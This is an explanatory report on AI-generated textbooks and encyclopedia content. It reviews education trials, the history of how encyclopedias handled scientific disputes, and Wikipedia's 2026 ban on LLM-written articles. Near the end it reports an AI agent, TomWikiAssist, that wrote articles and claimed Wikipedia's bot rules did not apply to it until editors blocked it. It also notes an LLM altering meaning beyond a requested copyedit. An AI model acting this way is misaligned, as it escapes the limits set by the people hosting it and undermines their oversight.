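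### How Learn Your Way rewrites a chapter

*Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (Martín, Globerson and colleagues, 2025) describes Learn Your Way, an experimental Google system that rewrites existing textbooks. A student chooses a grade level and an interest, such as basketball or art. Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro then rewrites the chapter for that reading level and replaces some of the examples to match the interest. For example, a passage on Newton's third law might use basketball players. The system uses the new text to make slides, an audio lesson, a diagram of the main ideas and an "immersive text" with quizzes, so a caveat lost in the rewriting would probably be missing from every format.

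The system aims for a target score on the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The sentence "Some cosmologists suspect that measurement errors cause the gap" has nine words and 16 syllables, which gives it a reading grade level of 8.9. Shortening it to "Measurement errors cause the gap" lowers the level to 5.2 but presents the suspicion as fact. The effect on a chapter would be smaller because the formula is meant for whole passages. Google also tells the model to keep the text factual. Nobody seems to have measured how often Learn Your Way drops such phrases, but the models that Belem and colleagues tested often changed the certainty of scientific findings when they rephrased them.

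Martín and colleagues had education experts rate the system's versions of ten chapters from OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks. The experts scored each criterion, such as accuracy or engagement, as 0, 0.5 or 1. The overall experience averaged above 0.90 on every criterion, and illustrations were the weakest component.

Raters judged accuracy by whether the material was "faithful to the source and accurate". If a chapter presented a false consensus, a faithful rewrite would repeat the error and might still score well. The coverage criterion also allowed the system to omit "immaterial details", and a rater could easily count a caveat as one. Two of the ten chapters were about evolution, which is settled science that part of the public disputes, but the published ratings are averages across all ten.

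### The Learn Your Way trial

In *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform*, Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues (2025) tested Learn Your Way on 60 students aged 15 to 18 from the Chicago area. They randomly assigned half to use it and half to read a digital copy of the original text. Everyone studied the same chapter, on brain development during adolescence, for 20 to 40 minutes and then took a test. Three to seven days later, 58 students took a shorter test.

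| | Learn Your Way | Digital textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, immediate test (out of 12) | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| Average score, delayed test (out of 6) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Average study time | 30 min 49 s | 22 min 5 s |
| Quizzes with feedback | Yes | No |

Google's announcement of the results, *Learn Your Way* (Elidan and Haramaty, 2025), calls them "compelling", but the statistical evidence is weaker than that. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a difference only in the expected direction, and got p-values of about 0.03 for both scores. Two-sided tests would give about 0.06, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

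The Learn Your Way group also studied for almost nine minutes longer. Heldreth and colleagues found no significant link between study time and scores, but with 30 students per group they could easily have missed one. The quizzes are a bigger problem for interpreting the result, because answering practice questions helps people remember what they read, whoever wrote it. Heldreth and colleagues acknowledge this and call for a comparison with a textbook that has ordinary quizzes. They also note that the trial covered one subject in a laboratory. Google funded the study and employs most of its authors.

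All 30 students who used the system said it made them more comfortable taking the test, compared with 70% of the textbook group.

The trial measured how well students remembered and understood a fixed text. The markers scored short answers only on knowledge of the chapter, so a student could get full marks without learning that researchers disagree about how far brain development explains teenage risk-taking, for example. Testing whether students understood a dispute would mean asking them what the positions are, how much support each has and what evidence divides them.

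### Larger trials

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 52 studies of AI in education that were rigorous enough to show cause and effect, and found mixed results. In Sierra Leone, 1,423 pupils had mathematics lessons with or without Google's Gemini Guided Learning for eight weeks. The AI lessons raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 60th percentile. But an AI tutor tested on 6,997 US middle school students slowed their mathematics practice and did not improve their learning overall on a later test.

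Another study in the review tested something closer to an AI textbook. Its 124 participants, who had majored in biology, studied meiosis, a type of cell division, either with a chatbot that drew on a textbook or by searching the textbook themselves. Those whose chatbot used both text and pictures scored better than those whose chatbot used only text, but not better than those who used the search tool.

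None of the 52 studies seems to have tested AI-made lessons on evolution, climate change or vaccines, or on any question that divides specialists. The closest is a 2024 experiment in which 91 university students in Germany used either ChatGPT or Google to research the safety of nanoparticles in sunscreen and recommend what to do. The ChatGPT group found the task less demanding but gave weaker arguments for their recommendations. This may be because the Google group had to weigh pages that disagreed, while ChatGPT had already combined the evidence into one answer. The ChatGPT group used GPT-3.5, which is now outdated, and asked questions rather than reading a lesson.

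### Lessons that teachers generate

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth studied what happens when teachers have AI write their materials. The trial included 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools in Turkey. A random group of teachers received a ChatGPT-based assistant adapted to the national curriculum, which they used over ten weeks in spring 2025, mainly for lecture notes, assignments and exams.

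Students of teachers in the assistant group became less motivated by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. Exam scores did not change on average, but they fell among students of teachers whose classes had already been doing worse. The other teachers could use their own AI tools, so the trial compared one assistant with whatever teachers would otherwise have done.

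The trial can't show whether the AI's lessons were accurate because the researchers neither observed classes nor analyzed the materials, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Walker and colleagues report that teachers accepted most of the output with little revision. If a model's notes on a scientific dispute left out one side, the teacher might be the only person who could catch the omission before the class saw them.

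An earlier trial in England was more encouraging. In it, 259 science teachers prepared lessons with or without ChatGPT, and the ChatGPT group saved 25 minutes a week with no detectable loss of quality in their plans. Teachers could spend some of that time checking the model's output on disputed topics, though the trial did not test whether they would. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Can an AI Teaching Assistant Improve Student Learning?* describes a trial of an AI teaching assistant in 90 schools in Bogotá, with results due in late 2026. That trial measures mathematics scores, so it will provide little evidence about disputed science.

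Bellwether (2026), a US education nonprofit, reported that AI-generated material full of typos and errors was appearing on Teachers Pay Teachers, an online marketplace where teachers get lesson plans and worksheets from one another. Quality control there was already weak before ChatGPT, but AI has made bad worksheets easier to produce.

### Errors that parents noticed

In August 2026, a parent at Farnsley Middle School in Kentucky found errors in the school's student agenda, including "Venecky" for Kentucky, as Schanie reported in *'Venecky' instead of Kentucky*. Sing Tao Daily's *肯塔基州中學派發錯誤學生手冊，家長質疑內容由人工智能生成* (2026) reported that the agenda also contained a distorted periodic table and that the school told pupils to tear out the faulty pages.

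The agenda from Farnsley Middle School was a planner with some reference pages. Schanie found in *New records show Farnsley Middle School designed seemingly AI-generated agenda* that the school had designed it and was one of only three in its district to print its own. The evidence that AI made the agenda seems to be its errors. Burns (2026), in *Welcome to 'Mane'?*, described the material as "packets" containing AI-generated misinformation, which makes it sound like a set of lessons.

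The following month, Houston parents complained about classwork they attributed to AI. KTRH's *As Schools Lean on Ai, HISD Parents Find ‘Misinformation’ in School Classwork* (2026) described a map with misspelled or invented places, a story whose characters changed names and a picture of odd-looking animals. The radio station was summarizing another report and gave few details.

Parents could spot these errors without knowing any science. A false claim that cosmologists have settled the cause of the Hubble tension is harder to notice than a misspelling, so parents' complaints are a poor guide to how often AI lessons misreport disputes. Several of the errors were in maps, tables or pictures. Martín and colleagues found that even the best image models struggled with educational illustrations, so these incidents may be better evidence about image generation than about AI-written text.

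Invented references are hard to notice, but anyone can check them by looking up the cited work. In 2025 Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, checked 18 references in *Mastering Machine Learning*, a textbook from the academic publisher Springer Nature. Two-thirds either didn't exist or had substantial errors, and the publisher later withdrew the book. LLMs are known for inventing references, but the author did not say whether he had used one, so it is unclear how much of the book, if any, AI wrote. Either way, the publisher's review missed faulty references that a search would have exposed.

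### How people vetted textbooks before

Traditionally, specialists wrote textbooks, and publishers sent the drafts to teachers and other specialists for comment. In some countries and US states, a public board then decided which books schools could use. These reviews caught many errors, but a board could also introduce new ones.

In 1974 the Texas State Board of Education adopted a rule that any textbook covering evolution had to present it as only one of several explanations of human origins. Biologists had long regarded the matter as settled, so the rule required false balance. Texas bought so many textbooks that publishers had a commercial reason to follow its rules in other states' books too. But the rule and the books were public, so critics could point to the exact wording. The board repealed the rule in 1984 after the state's attorney general concluded that it was unconstitutional.

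Texas now publishes its own curriculum, Bluebonnet. The state is spending more than $8 million to correct thousands of errors in its text and images, according to Rowe (2026) in *Texas to spend $8 million to fix errors in controversial Bluebonnet curriculum*. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the errors, so they mainly show that official materials can be badly checked too. A Colorado school district dropped its plan to use Bluebonnet's reading materials because of the errors and the focus on Texas, as Ayala (2026) reported in *Colorado district mirroring Houston ISD reforms backtracks on Bluebonnet*. Because every school received the same materials, people in another state could benefit from the complaints in Texas.

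EdReports, a US organization that evaluates school materials, looked at what ten curriculum and education technology companies said publicly about their AI features. Only one cited outside evidence that its AI tool improved student outcomes (*AI in K-12 Instructional Materials*, 2026). Others cited research done on an established product before the company added AI, or their membership in industry groups that don't test products. EdReports did not test the products either, so some may work well without published evidence.

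Existing reviews of AI products mostly cover privacy, safety, bias and transparency. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that had rated more than 2,800 education products for their learning potential, paused those ratings in January 2026 to focus on AI's risks. Government guidance has a similar emphasis. Pennsylvania's education department tells schools to find out who controls the data they enter into an AI tool and to limit what the tool collects, News From The States reported. The US Department of Education has given districts little guidance on buying AI, according to Education Week (2026), though Chicago's public schools now block outside AI products they haven't approved. A product could meet all these privacy requirements and still teach pupils that a disputed scientific question is settled.

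### A different text for each pupil

A textbook board reads the same book that pupils will read, but Learn Your Way can produce nine versions of every chapter from just three grade levels and three interests. Martín and colleagues had experts rate three versions of each of ten chapters, or 30 of a possible 90. A full range of grades and interests would produce far more versions, and the model may write a different text each time, even for the same choices.

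A reviewer reading a sample could find a slant that the model gave every version of a chapter, but rare errors are much harder to find. If one version in 100 misreported a dispute, a board that read 50 at random would have a 61% chance of seeing none of the bad ones. It would have to read about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. At that error rate, 10,000 out of a million pupils would receive a bad version.

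Pupils and parents would also find it harder to compare what they had read if pages differed from child to child. One well-informed parent can get a shared page corrected for the whole class, but may fix only one child's copy when each child has a different one. A teacher may not know what the rest of the class has read.

Learn Your Way currently adapts to grade level and interests, but Martín and colleagues suggest that future versions could use other learner characteristics. If these came to include a family's beliefs, two pupils in the same class could read different accounts of whether humans evolved. Personalization could still help pupils learn about real scientific disputes, as long as each version described the same division of opinion. A younger pupil might learn only that cosmologists disagree about the Hubble tension, while an older one could study the measurements.

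Human reviewers can still check personalized text if there are enough of them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) describes a British trial in which human tutors reviewed each message from Google's LearnLM before pupils saw it, and approved the vast majority. The trial involved 165 pupils, and doing the same for a whole country would take a great many tutors.

A course can also be personalized without rewriting its lessons. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 1,047 high school students in Taipei took a programming course with the same lessons and the same AI tutor. The only difference was the order of the practice problems, which an algorithm chose for some students and which went from easy to hard for the others. Walker and colleagues report that the personalized order raised scores by 0.15 standard deviations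 on the final exam, which students took without AI. The tutor's answers still varied from student to student, but a reviewer could have read every lesson in advance.

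## What earlier encyclopedias did about disagreement, and what worked

Textbook boards review books before pupils read them. Encyclopedia publishers have tried other safeguards since the 18th century, including signed articles, public discussion and fixed terms for expressing uncertainty. Most of these have failed at least once. Researchers have measured the effects of only a few, so much of the evidence comes from individual cases, and some of the best-documented cases concern religion or politics.

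### Diderot's cross-references

The *Encyclopédie*, which Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert began publishing in Paris in 1751, needed a royal license and had well over 100 contributors, who often disagreed. According to its Preliminary Discourse, quoted in *Mapping 18th Century Structures of Knowledge*, other dictionaries used cross-references only to explain one article by another, while the *Encyclopédie* used them mainly to show how subjects connect.

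In the article "Encyclopédie" (1755), Diderot described how a cross-reference could lead from an article that stated an official doctrine to one whose principles contradicted it, and so undermine opinions that no author dared to attack openly. *A Diderot Pictorial Encyclopedia of Trades and Industry* calls this the "barbed cross-reference". Its example is an article on Belbuch and Zeombuch, gods of the Vandals, that referred readers to an article on immortality and the soul. A censor who read only the first article would find nothing to forbid, but a reader who followed the reference might wonder whether Christian beliefs had better support.

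Only readers who understood the hint learned that there was a disagreement. Everyone else read only the official view, and neither group learned how many scholars held each position. The hints didn't stay secret either. In 1759 a royal prosecutor complained about the cross-references in particular, and the royal council withdrew the license.

Diderot carried on without it, but his printer, André Le Breton, secretly cut passages he thought would cause trouble. Diderot noticed in 1764, too late to restore them. Scholars later recovered many of the passages, but only because a set of proofs had survived. Readers at the time had no earlier version to compare with the printed one.

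### Britannica's signed articles

The Encyclopædia Britannica, founded in Edinburgh in 1768, eventually printed the author's initials under its major articles, with a key to the full names. When articles are signed, readers know whose judgment they are reading and critics know whom to argue with. Signing can also make honest reporting risky, and a cautious author might leave disputed scholarship out. In 1875 the Scottish scholar William Robertson Smith signed an article on the Bible that treated the books traditionally attributed to Moses as the work of several authors from different periods. His church tried him for heresy, and he lost his professorship in 1881.

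A signature also doesn't prevent an expert from presenting a personal theory as the accepted one. Margaret Murray, a British Egyptologist, believed that the people tried as witches in early modern Europe had belonged to an organized pagan religion. Most specialists on the trials rejected this, but Murray wrote the article on witchcraft for Britannica's 1929 edition and presented her theory as fact. The article stayed in print until 1969. Readers couldn't tell from Murray's initials on the article that other historians disagreed.

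Signed articles also become outdated. Harvey Einbinder, a consulting physicist, noticed that the Galileo article in the 1958 printing of the Britannica repeated the legend of the Leaning Tower of Pisa experiment, which a scholar had discredited more than 20 years earlier. He collected other errors and published them in a 1964 book, *The Myth of the Britannica*. Westcott (1966), reviewing the encyclopedia for the Australian newspaper The Age, cited the book's count of 666 articles in the 1963 edition that came from earlier editions, some from as far back as 1875. Many of the authors must have been dead by then and could no longer defend or correct what they had written.

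Robert Hutchins, the chairman of Britannica's board, had already replied to Einbinder's first magazine articles, saying that they faulted "only 90 out of Britannica's 42,000 articles", according to Kirkus Reviews. That is about 0.2%, but Einbinder had not checked all 42,000, so the figure is a minimum. He was, however, looking for bad articles, so his collection can't show how common they were.

The cause was partly money. According to a 1964 review in The New York Review of Books, the economics of publishing seemed to rule out revising the whole work at once, so editors revised it piece by piece and shortened most of the long old entries without replacing them. When Britannica produced a completely new edition in 1974, its first in 45 years, it spent $32 million on 43 million words, according to Wolfe in *Essays, New & Selected*.

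### One editorial line: the Great Soviet Encyclopedia

Britannica's editors could print a view that the government disliked. The Great Soviet Encyclopedia, published in three editions between 1926 and 1978, followed the Communist Party's line, which was wrong about biology for years.

Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist, rejected genetics and claimed that plants could pass on traits acquired from their surroundings. Borinskaya (2019) recounts in *Lysenkoism against Genetics* that Lysenko's victory was complete in August 1948, at a meeting of the Soviet agricultural academy that Joseph Stalin personally directed. The state dismissed or imprisoned more than 3,000 biologists during the campaign against genetics, and Borinskaya describes substantial losses in agriculture, genetics, evolutionary theory and molecular biology. The second edition of the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*, which began to appear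 in 1949, treated Lysenko's doctrine as established biology and genetics as a false science.

A rule of due weight would not have helped. An honest editor in Moscow who counted the positions in Soviet journals in 1950 would have found almost unanimous support for Lysenko, because biologists who disagreed could no longer publish. Counting sources measures expert opinion only where experts are free to dissent. The editor could have learned the truth from foreign journals, but not from a rival Soviet encyclopedia.

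The publisher could correct the work quickly when it wanted to. After Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, was arrested in 1953, it advised subscribers to cut out the article on him and sent them replacement pages on the Bering Sea and other subjects. It did not correct its coverage of genetics until the third edition, which began to appear in 1969, several years after Lysenko lost power.

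### Wikipedia's content rules

Wikipedia relies on rules that any editor can invoke against any other. It has no board to set a position and no named author responsible for an article. An old copy of its neutral point of view policy includes early advice from Jimmy Wales, who founded the site with Larry Sanger in 2001, to "write about what people believe, rather than what is so." Two people who disagree about whether cold fusion works can still agree about who believes it does and why.

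The current policy is less detached. Editors should state uncontested facts plainly, attribute contested claims to the people who make them, and give each view its due weight. To judge how much weight a view is due, the policy still uses a test that Wales proposed in 2003:

- If most specialists hold a view, an editor should easily find it in standard reference texts.
- If a significant minority holds it, an editor should easily be able to name prominent supporters.
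- If hardly anyone holds it, it doesn't belong in a general article, even if it is true and the editor can prove it.

The policy also discourages editors from putting criticism in a separate section. Readers may take that section as doubtful and the rest of the article as undisputed, so editors should work the debate into the main text. By this standard, the "Controversies and Alternative Views" section in Grokipedia's climate article was wrong in structure as well as content.

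Two more rules limit what editors can add. Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires a citation that directly supports any quotation and any statement that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Its no original research policy forbids editors to combine sources into a conclusion that none of them states. Suppose an editor found 60 papers that explain the Hubble tension by new physics and 20 that attribute it to measurement errors. The editor could not write that most physicists favor new physics without a source for that claim, such as a survey. The rule is sensible because paper counts can misrepresent expert opinion. But it also means an article can't report a change in expert opinion until someone else has published it.

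The history and talk page (discussion page) of each Wikipedia article are public, so a cut like Le Breton's would be visible within seconds, and anyone could undo it. But this openness can also let the most persistent person win. In an argument over the cold fusion article, one editor complained that a single user could wear out everyone neutral by repeatedly bringing up the same studies, without ever editing the article.

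### The origin of COVID-19 on Wikipedia

The dispute over the origin of the COVID-19 virus shows how the rules worked in practice. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* that condemned as conspiracy theories any suggestion that the virus did not have a natural origin. A Wikipedia editor looking for reliable sources that spring would have found this statement and little on the other side. Sanger recounts in *Revive the original neutrality policy*, citing a report on the technology site CNET, that Wikipedia's articles either left out the idea of a laboratory leak or called it a conspiracy theory.

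In May 2021, 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory accident both remained viable. Prominent scientists now took the idea of a laboratory accident seriously, which roughly meets Wales's test for a minority view. On Wikipedia's talk pages, editors fought over whether news reports were good enough sources or whether the site's stricter standard for medical claims applied. According to Wikipedia's account of its own pandemic coverage, CNET described an "endless war" in which some editors had used false accounts to make their side look larger.

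Wikipedia now has a long article on the laboratory leak. It calls the leak a highly controversial hypothesis and says that most scientists believe the virus spread naturally from animals. A separate article on the origin of the virus says that explanations other than natural spread "are not supported by evidence". The two articles cite many of the same facts but leave different impressions.

A survey of 168 experts, published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, provides an independent check on both articles. On average, the experts gave a natural origin a probability of 77% and a research accident 21%. The first article's summary fits these figures well. The second article's wording is harder to defend, although an expert could think an accident fairly probable on general grounds and still agree that nobody has found direct evidence of one.

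So the rules produced something close to a false consensus for about a year. Editors corrected it only after published opinion had shifted, and they never corrected it evenly. But an outsider can look up what each article said on any date and who argued for the wording, which nobody can do for Britannica's witchcraft article.

### Accuracy: the 2005 *Nature* comparison

In December 2005 the journal *Nature* published the best-known comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its news staff sent specialists pairs of science articles without saying which encyclopedia each came from, and received usable reviews of 42 pairs. The reviewers found 162 factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. They found four serious errors in each encyclopedia. News reports around the world said that Wikipedia was almost as accurate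 as Britannica.

Britannica replied three months later. Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more errors even by *Nature*'s count, and made several complaints about the method:

- Some texts did not come from the main encyclopedia, but from its yearbooks or its edition for younger readers.
- Some reviewers judged excerpts. One saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids, and *Nature* counted as omissions things that the rest of the article covered.
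- The text on the aldol reaction combined passages from two articles with linking words by *Nature*'s staff.
- *Nature* did not check the reviewers' own claims and counted small mistakes the same as large ones.

*Nature* refused to retract the study. It argued that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both equally. This is a fair answer to the complaint about unchecked reviewers, but it answers the complaint about excerpts only if *Nature* shortened Wikipedia's articles just as often.

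One of the disputed errors was the term "early *Homo sapiens*" in a short article on Acheulean stone tools, which the reviewer wanted replaced with *Homo heidelbergensis*. Encyclopædia Britannica answered that many specialists on human evolution use the reviewer's term and many do not, and that it had left out this disagreement to avoid distracting lay readers. Neither party seems to have considered adding a brief note that the classification is disputed. *Nature*'s method could only count the term as right or wrong, so the study provides evidence about factual accuracy but little evidence about how either encyclopedia handled disputes.

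The blog post *Looking At Controversy Through The Eyes Of Britannica and Wikipedia* compared the two encyclopedias' coverage of cold fusion and found Wikipedia's 247-word introduction more useful than Britannica's entire article. According to the introduction, most scientists considered the research pseudoscience and nobody had reproduced the results. It also included the proponents' response. Wikipedia has no printing costs, so its editors have less reason to leave out a dispute to save space.

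### Slant: Greenstein and Zhu

Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School compared the two encyclopedias on slant instead of accuracy, using an index that other economists had developed for newspapers. The index scores phrases such as "civil rights" and "illegal immigration" by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress use them more, according to Wikipedia's description of their earlier study of 28,382 of its articles.

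A 2018 study compared 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on US politics. An article's slant was negative if it leaned Democratic and positive if it leaned Republican, and its bias was the size of the slant regardless of direction. Two articles with slants of −0.3 and 0.3 therefore have an average slant of zero but an average bias of 0.3. Wikipedia's articles leaned further toward the Democrats than Britannica's and were also more biased. The gap in bias was smaller for articles that Wikipedia's editors had revised more often. Wikipedia's articles also tend to be longer, so they contain more of the partisan phrases used to measure slant, and per word the two encyclopedias hardly differed.

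The result for revisions supports the idea that argument among editors removes slant but doesn't prove it, because heavily revised articles are also the ones people read and care about most. That result also concerns politics, but a 2019 study by Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues included science articles. It found that teams of editors with opposing political views produced better articles than like-minded teams. The researchers judged quality by Wikipedia's own grades, which don't directly measure whether an article treats a dispute fairly.

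These findings suggest that open editing works best where many people with different views take part. An article on a dispute within a small specialty may have two or three regular editors, all on the same side.

### Sanger's criticism and the replies

Sanger argues that Wikipedia has given up neutrality. In his last draft of the policy, from January 2002, articles were not to "state, imply, or insinuate that any one side is correct". The current policy lets articles state the mainstream academic view as fact. He objects most to making neutrality depend on "reliable sources", because people with different worldviews disagree about which sources are reliable. He argues that if editors choose the sources first, they decide the range of acceptable opinion before they discuss balance. The Washington Examiner's *What happened to Wikipedia’s neutrality?* makes the same complaint and adds that views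 Wikipedia once tolerated became "fringe" when their sources no longer qualified as reliable.

The Soviet case shows that the danger is real, but Sanger's remedy would create false balance on settled questions. If an article could not imply that either side was correct, it could not say that vaccines don't cause autism. Sanger also faults the policy for favoring some views regardless of how common they are in the general population, but the popularity of a belief about vaccines is not evidence that it is true. His case is stronger on religion and politics, where much of the disagreement is about values. He accepts that an encyclopedia can't include every crank's views, so he too needs some test for which views to include.

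Defenders of the current policy can also point out that it changed less than Sanger suggests. Versions from Wikipedia's first years already told editors not to treat pseudoscience as equal to science. Wikipedia has changed more in its willingness to say outright that a fringe view is false. In *Elon Musk and the right's war on Wikipedia*, White answers critics like Sanger by describing the attacks as part of a campaign against free access to information. That may explain why some people repeat the criticism, but it doesn't bear on whether the source rules are fair.

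On the origin of COVID-19, both sides are partly right. Sanger says that Wikipedia doesn't report the controversy at all, but it has a long article on the subject. However, the sentence he quotes about explanations "not supported by evidence" does understate how divided specialists are.

### The price of expert approval

Sanger has twice tried to run an encyclopedia in which experts approve the articles. He was editor-in-chief of Nupedia, which Wales launched in 2000. Each article went through seven stages, including expert review, public review and two rounds of copyediting. Nupedia had finished about 25 articles when it closed in 2003. Wikipedia, which began as a way to produce drafts for Nupedia, passed 15,000 articles in its first year.

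His second attempt, Citizendium, opened to the public in 2007. Anyone could write for it under their real name, and specialists could settle disputes and approve finished articles. By 2011 it had about 16,000 articles, of which experts had approved around 160, or 1%. The bottleneck was evidently review, because too few specialists were willing to check articles without pay or academic credit.

Expert approval also requires someone to decide who the experts are. Citizendium let practitioners of alternative medicine serve as editors in its "Healing Arts" group, and critics complained that its homeopathy article was too favorable. Homeopaths know a great deal about homeopathy, but as Murray's work on witchcraft trials showed, knowing a subject well doesn't guarantee a reliable account of it.

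Checking existing text takes much less work than writing it. A group of Wikipedia editors started Veropedia in October 2007. The project selected good Wikipedia articles, had any faults fixed on Wikipedia, and then kept a stable copy. It had more than 5,800 articles within a year. But the people who chose the articles were mostly experienced editors, not specialists, and the project still closed.

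### Three methods for live disputes

Specialists regularly write and check reference articles under some conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cochrane and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) have all kept experts doing this for decades, and each handles disagreement differently.

The Stanford encyclopedia has been online since 1995. Its editors commission a specialist to write and sign each entry, and other specialists referee it before publication. The author agrees to keep the entry current, normally by revising it every few years, and the editors can replace an author who doesn't. They archive a permanent copy of the whole encyclopedia four times a year, so readers can cite a fixed version and see what changed. Refereeing and regular revision address the two problems that damaged Britannica's signed articles. Referees could have challenged Murray, and an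 author revising on schedule would have caught the legend about Galileo.

The encyclopedia covers at least one dispute among physicists in depth. Physicists agree on what quantum mechanics predicts but not on what it implies about the world. The main interpretations have separate entries, several written by people who helped develop or defend them. For example, Lev Vaidman, who supports the many-worlds interpretation, wrote the entry on it. Readers get each position from someone who understands it thoroughly. Diderot's readers could do the same by following cross-references, but this encyclopedia presents the disagreement openly. However, the entries don't show how many physicists hold each view, and someone who reads only one may get a lopsided picture.

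Cochrane's reviewers may be tempted to choose studies that suit a conclusion, so they first publish a protocol stating the question, how they will search and which studies they will accept. At least two people then select the studies independently. The reviewers grade the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high and drops if the trials have design flaws, contradict one another, cover different patients or treatments from those in question, give imprecise results or seem to be missing unpublished data. Readers can see why a grade is low and dispute a particular step.

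Cochrane's methods didn't prevent a dispute over its 2023 review of ways to slow respiratory viruses. Combining nine trials, the reviewers estimated that people asked to wear masks had a 5% lower risk of a flu-like or COVID-like illness than people who weren't, with a margin of error from 16% lower to 9% higher. They concluded, with moderate certainty, that wearing masks "probably makes little or no difference". Commentators announced that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, replied that the results were inconclusive, partly because many people in the trials hadn't worn their masks, and apologized for the wording of the summary. The lead author, Tom Jefferson, objected to her statement. The protocol and grades had made the evidence easy to inspect, but a Cochrane review has no place for a minority opinion.

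The IPCC, a United Nations body, reports on climate research every six or seven years. Any expert can comment on its drafts, the authors must answer every comment in writing, and the panel publishes both. Its 2021 report on the physical science had 234 authors and received more than 78,000 comments. The panel instructs authors to describe differing scientific views, and a government that disagrees with a text can have its objection recorded. Governments also approve each line of the summary, the part most people read, so scientists control the evidence but not all of the summary's wording.

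IPCC authors express uncertainty in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Separately, they rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and combine the two into a level of confidence. Readers can therefore tell a real dispute, where the evidence is robust but agreement is low, from a question that nobody can answer yet, where the evidence is limited. The terms help less if readers don't know the definitions. In 2014, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers in 24 countries took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numbers beside the words improved their understanding.

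Even this much review can miss a bad source. The panel's 2007 report said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The date came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a magazine article based on an interview. Reviewers had questioned the passage, but it stayed in, and the IPCC admitted the mistake only in 2010. It has since adopted a formal procedure for handling reported errors. The 2007 report also projected a sea-level rise of 18 to 59 centimeters by the 2090s, but left out faster ice flow because scientists understood it too poorly to agree on a figure. The report disclosed this, but anyone who saw only the range would have thought the experts were more certain than they were.

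| | Who is answerable | How it records dissent | How it corrects errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britannica, signed articles | Named author and publisher | At the author's discretion | New printing or edition |
| Wikipedia | Editors collectively, under account names | In proportion to sources; arguments on talk pages | Anyone can edit; all versions stay public |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Named author, referees and editors | Within entries and in separate entries by rival specialists | Author must revise; old versions stay in the archive |
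| Cochrane | Named review team and editors | Grades of certainty; published comments | Updated review, amendment or withdrawal |
| IPCC | Named authors; governments for the summary | Ratings of agreement; published comments and replies | Formal error procedure; next report |

All three specialist methods are slow and cover few topics. The Stanford encyclopedia has about 1,800 entries after 30 years, and Cochrane has roughly 9,000 reviews. In 2017, Rohit Borah and colleagues examined 195 systematic reviews of medical research and found that the reviews took an average of 67 weeks from registration to publication. Cochrane's reviewers would need centuries to cover English Wikipedia's seven million articles, but most of those articles have no expert dispute to report.

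## Safeguards for AI-written reference works

An encyclopedia can refuse machine-written text, or let an LLM write and have people check the result. Wikipedia's volunteers have refused it in several language editions. No encyclopedia seems to have had specialists check LLM-written text on a large scale, so the evidence for that approach comes from tests of its separate parts.

### English Wikipedia's ban

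In 2023 English Wikipedia's editors considered a ban on AI "too harsh" because AI made them more productive, according to *Artificial intelligence in Wikimedia projects*. But by August 2025 they had let administrators delete obviously machine-written, unchecked articles without the usual seven-day discussion. They did so because people could generate bogus articles faster than volunteers could remove them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles*.

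A guideline followed in November. Willison (2025) quotes its main point, that LLMs "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch". An editor could still have a model rewrite an existing article. On March 20, 2026, the editors closed that gap, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Under the new rule, which Dakota Free Press' *Beat It, Bots* (2026) reprints, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", with two exceptions:

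- Editors may ask an LLM for basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after checking, as long as the LLM adds no content.
- They may use one to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* adds that the editor must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation.

The first exception comes with a warning that an LLM can do more than it was asked and change what a sentence means, as one did to a student's essay in an experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues.

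Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports the vote as 40 to 2, crediting 404 Media, while other reports give 44 to 2. About 95% were in favor on either count, but fewer than 50 people voted on a rule for an encyclopedia of seven million articles. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the rule, said "the mood was shifting, with holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry" (Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues, 2026, *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*).

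One cause of the worry was TomWikiAssist, an account that described itself as an AI agent running on Claude. It wrote articles and argued that Wikipedia's bot rules should not apply to it. Editors blocked it, the first time they had blocked a self-declared AI agent, according to Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) in *Entirety of Wikinews to be shut down*. Lebleu worried about scale, because an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", as Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

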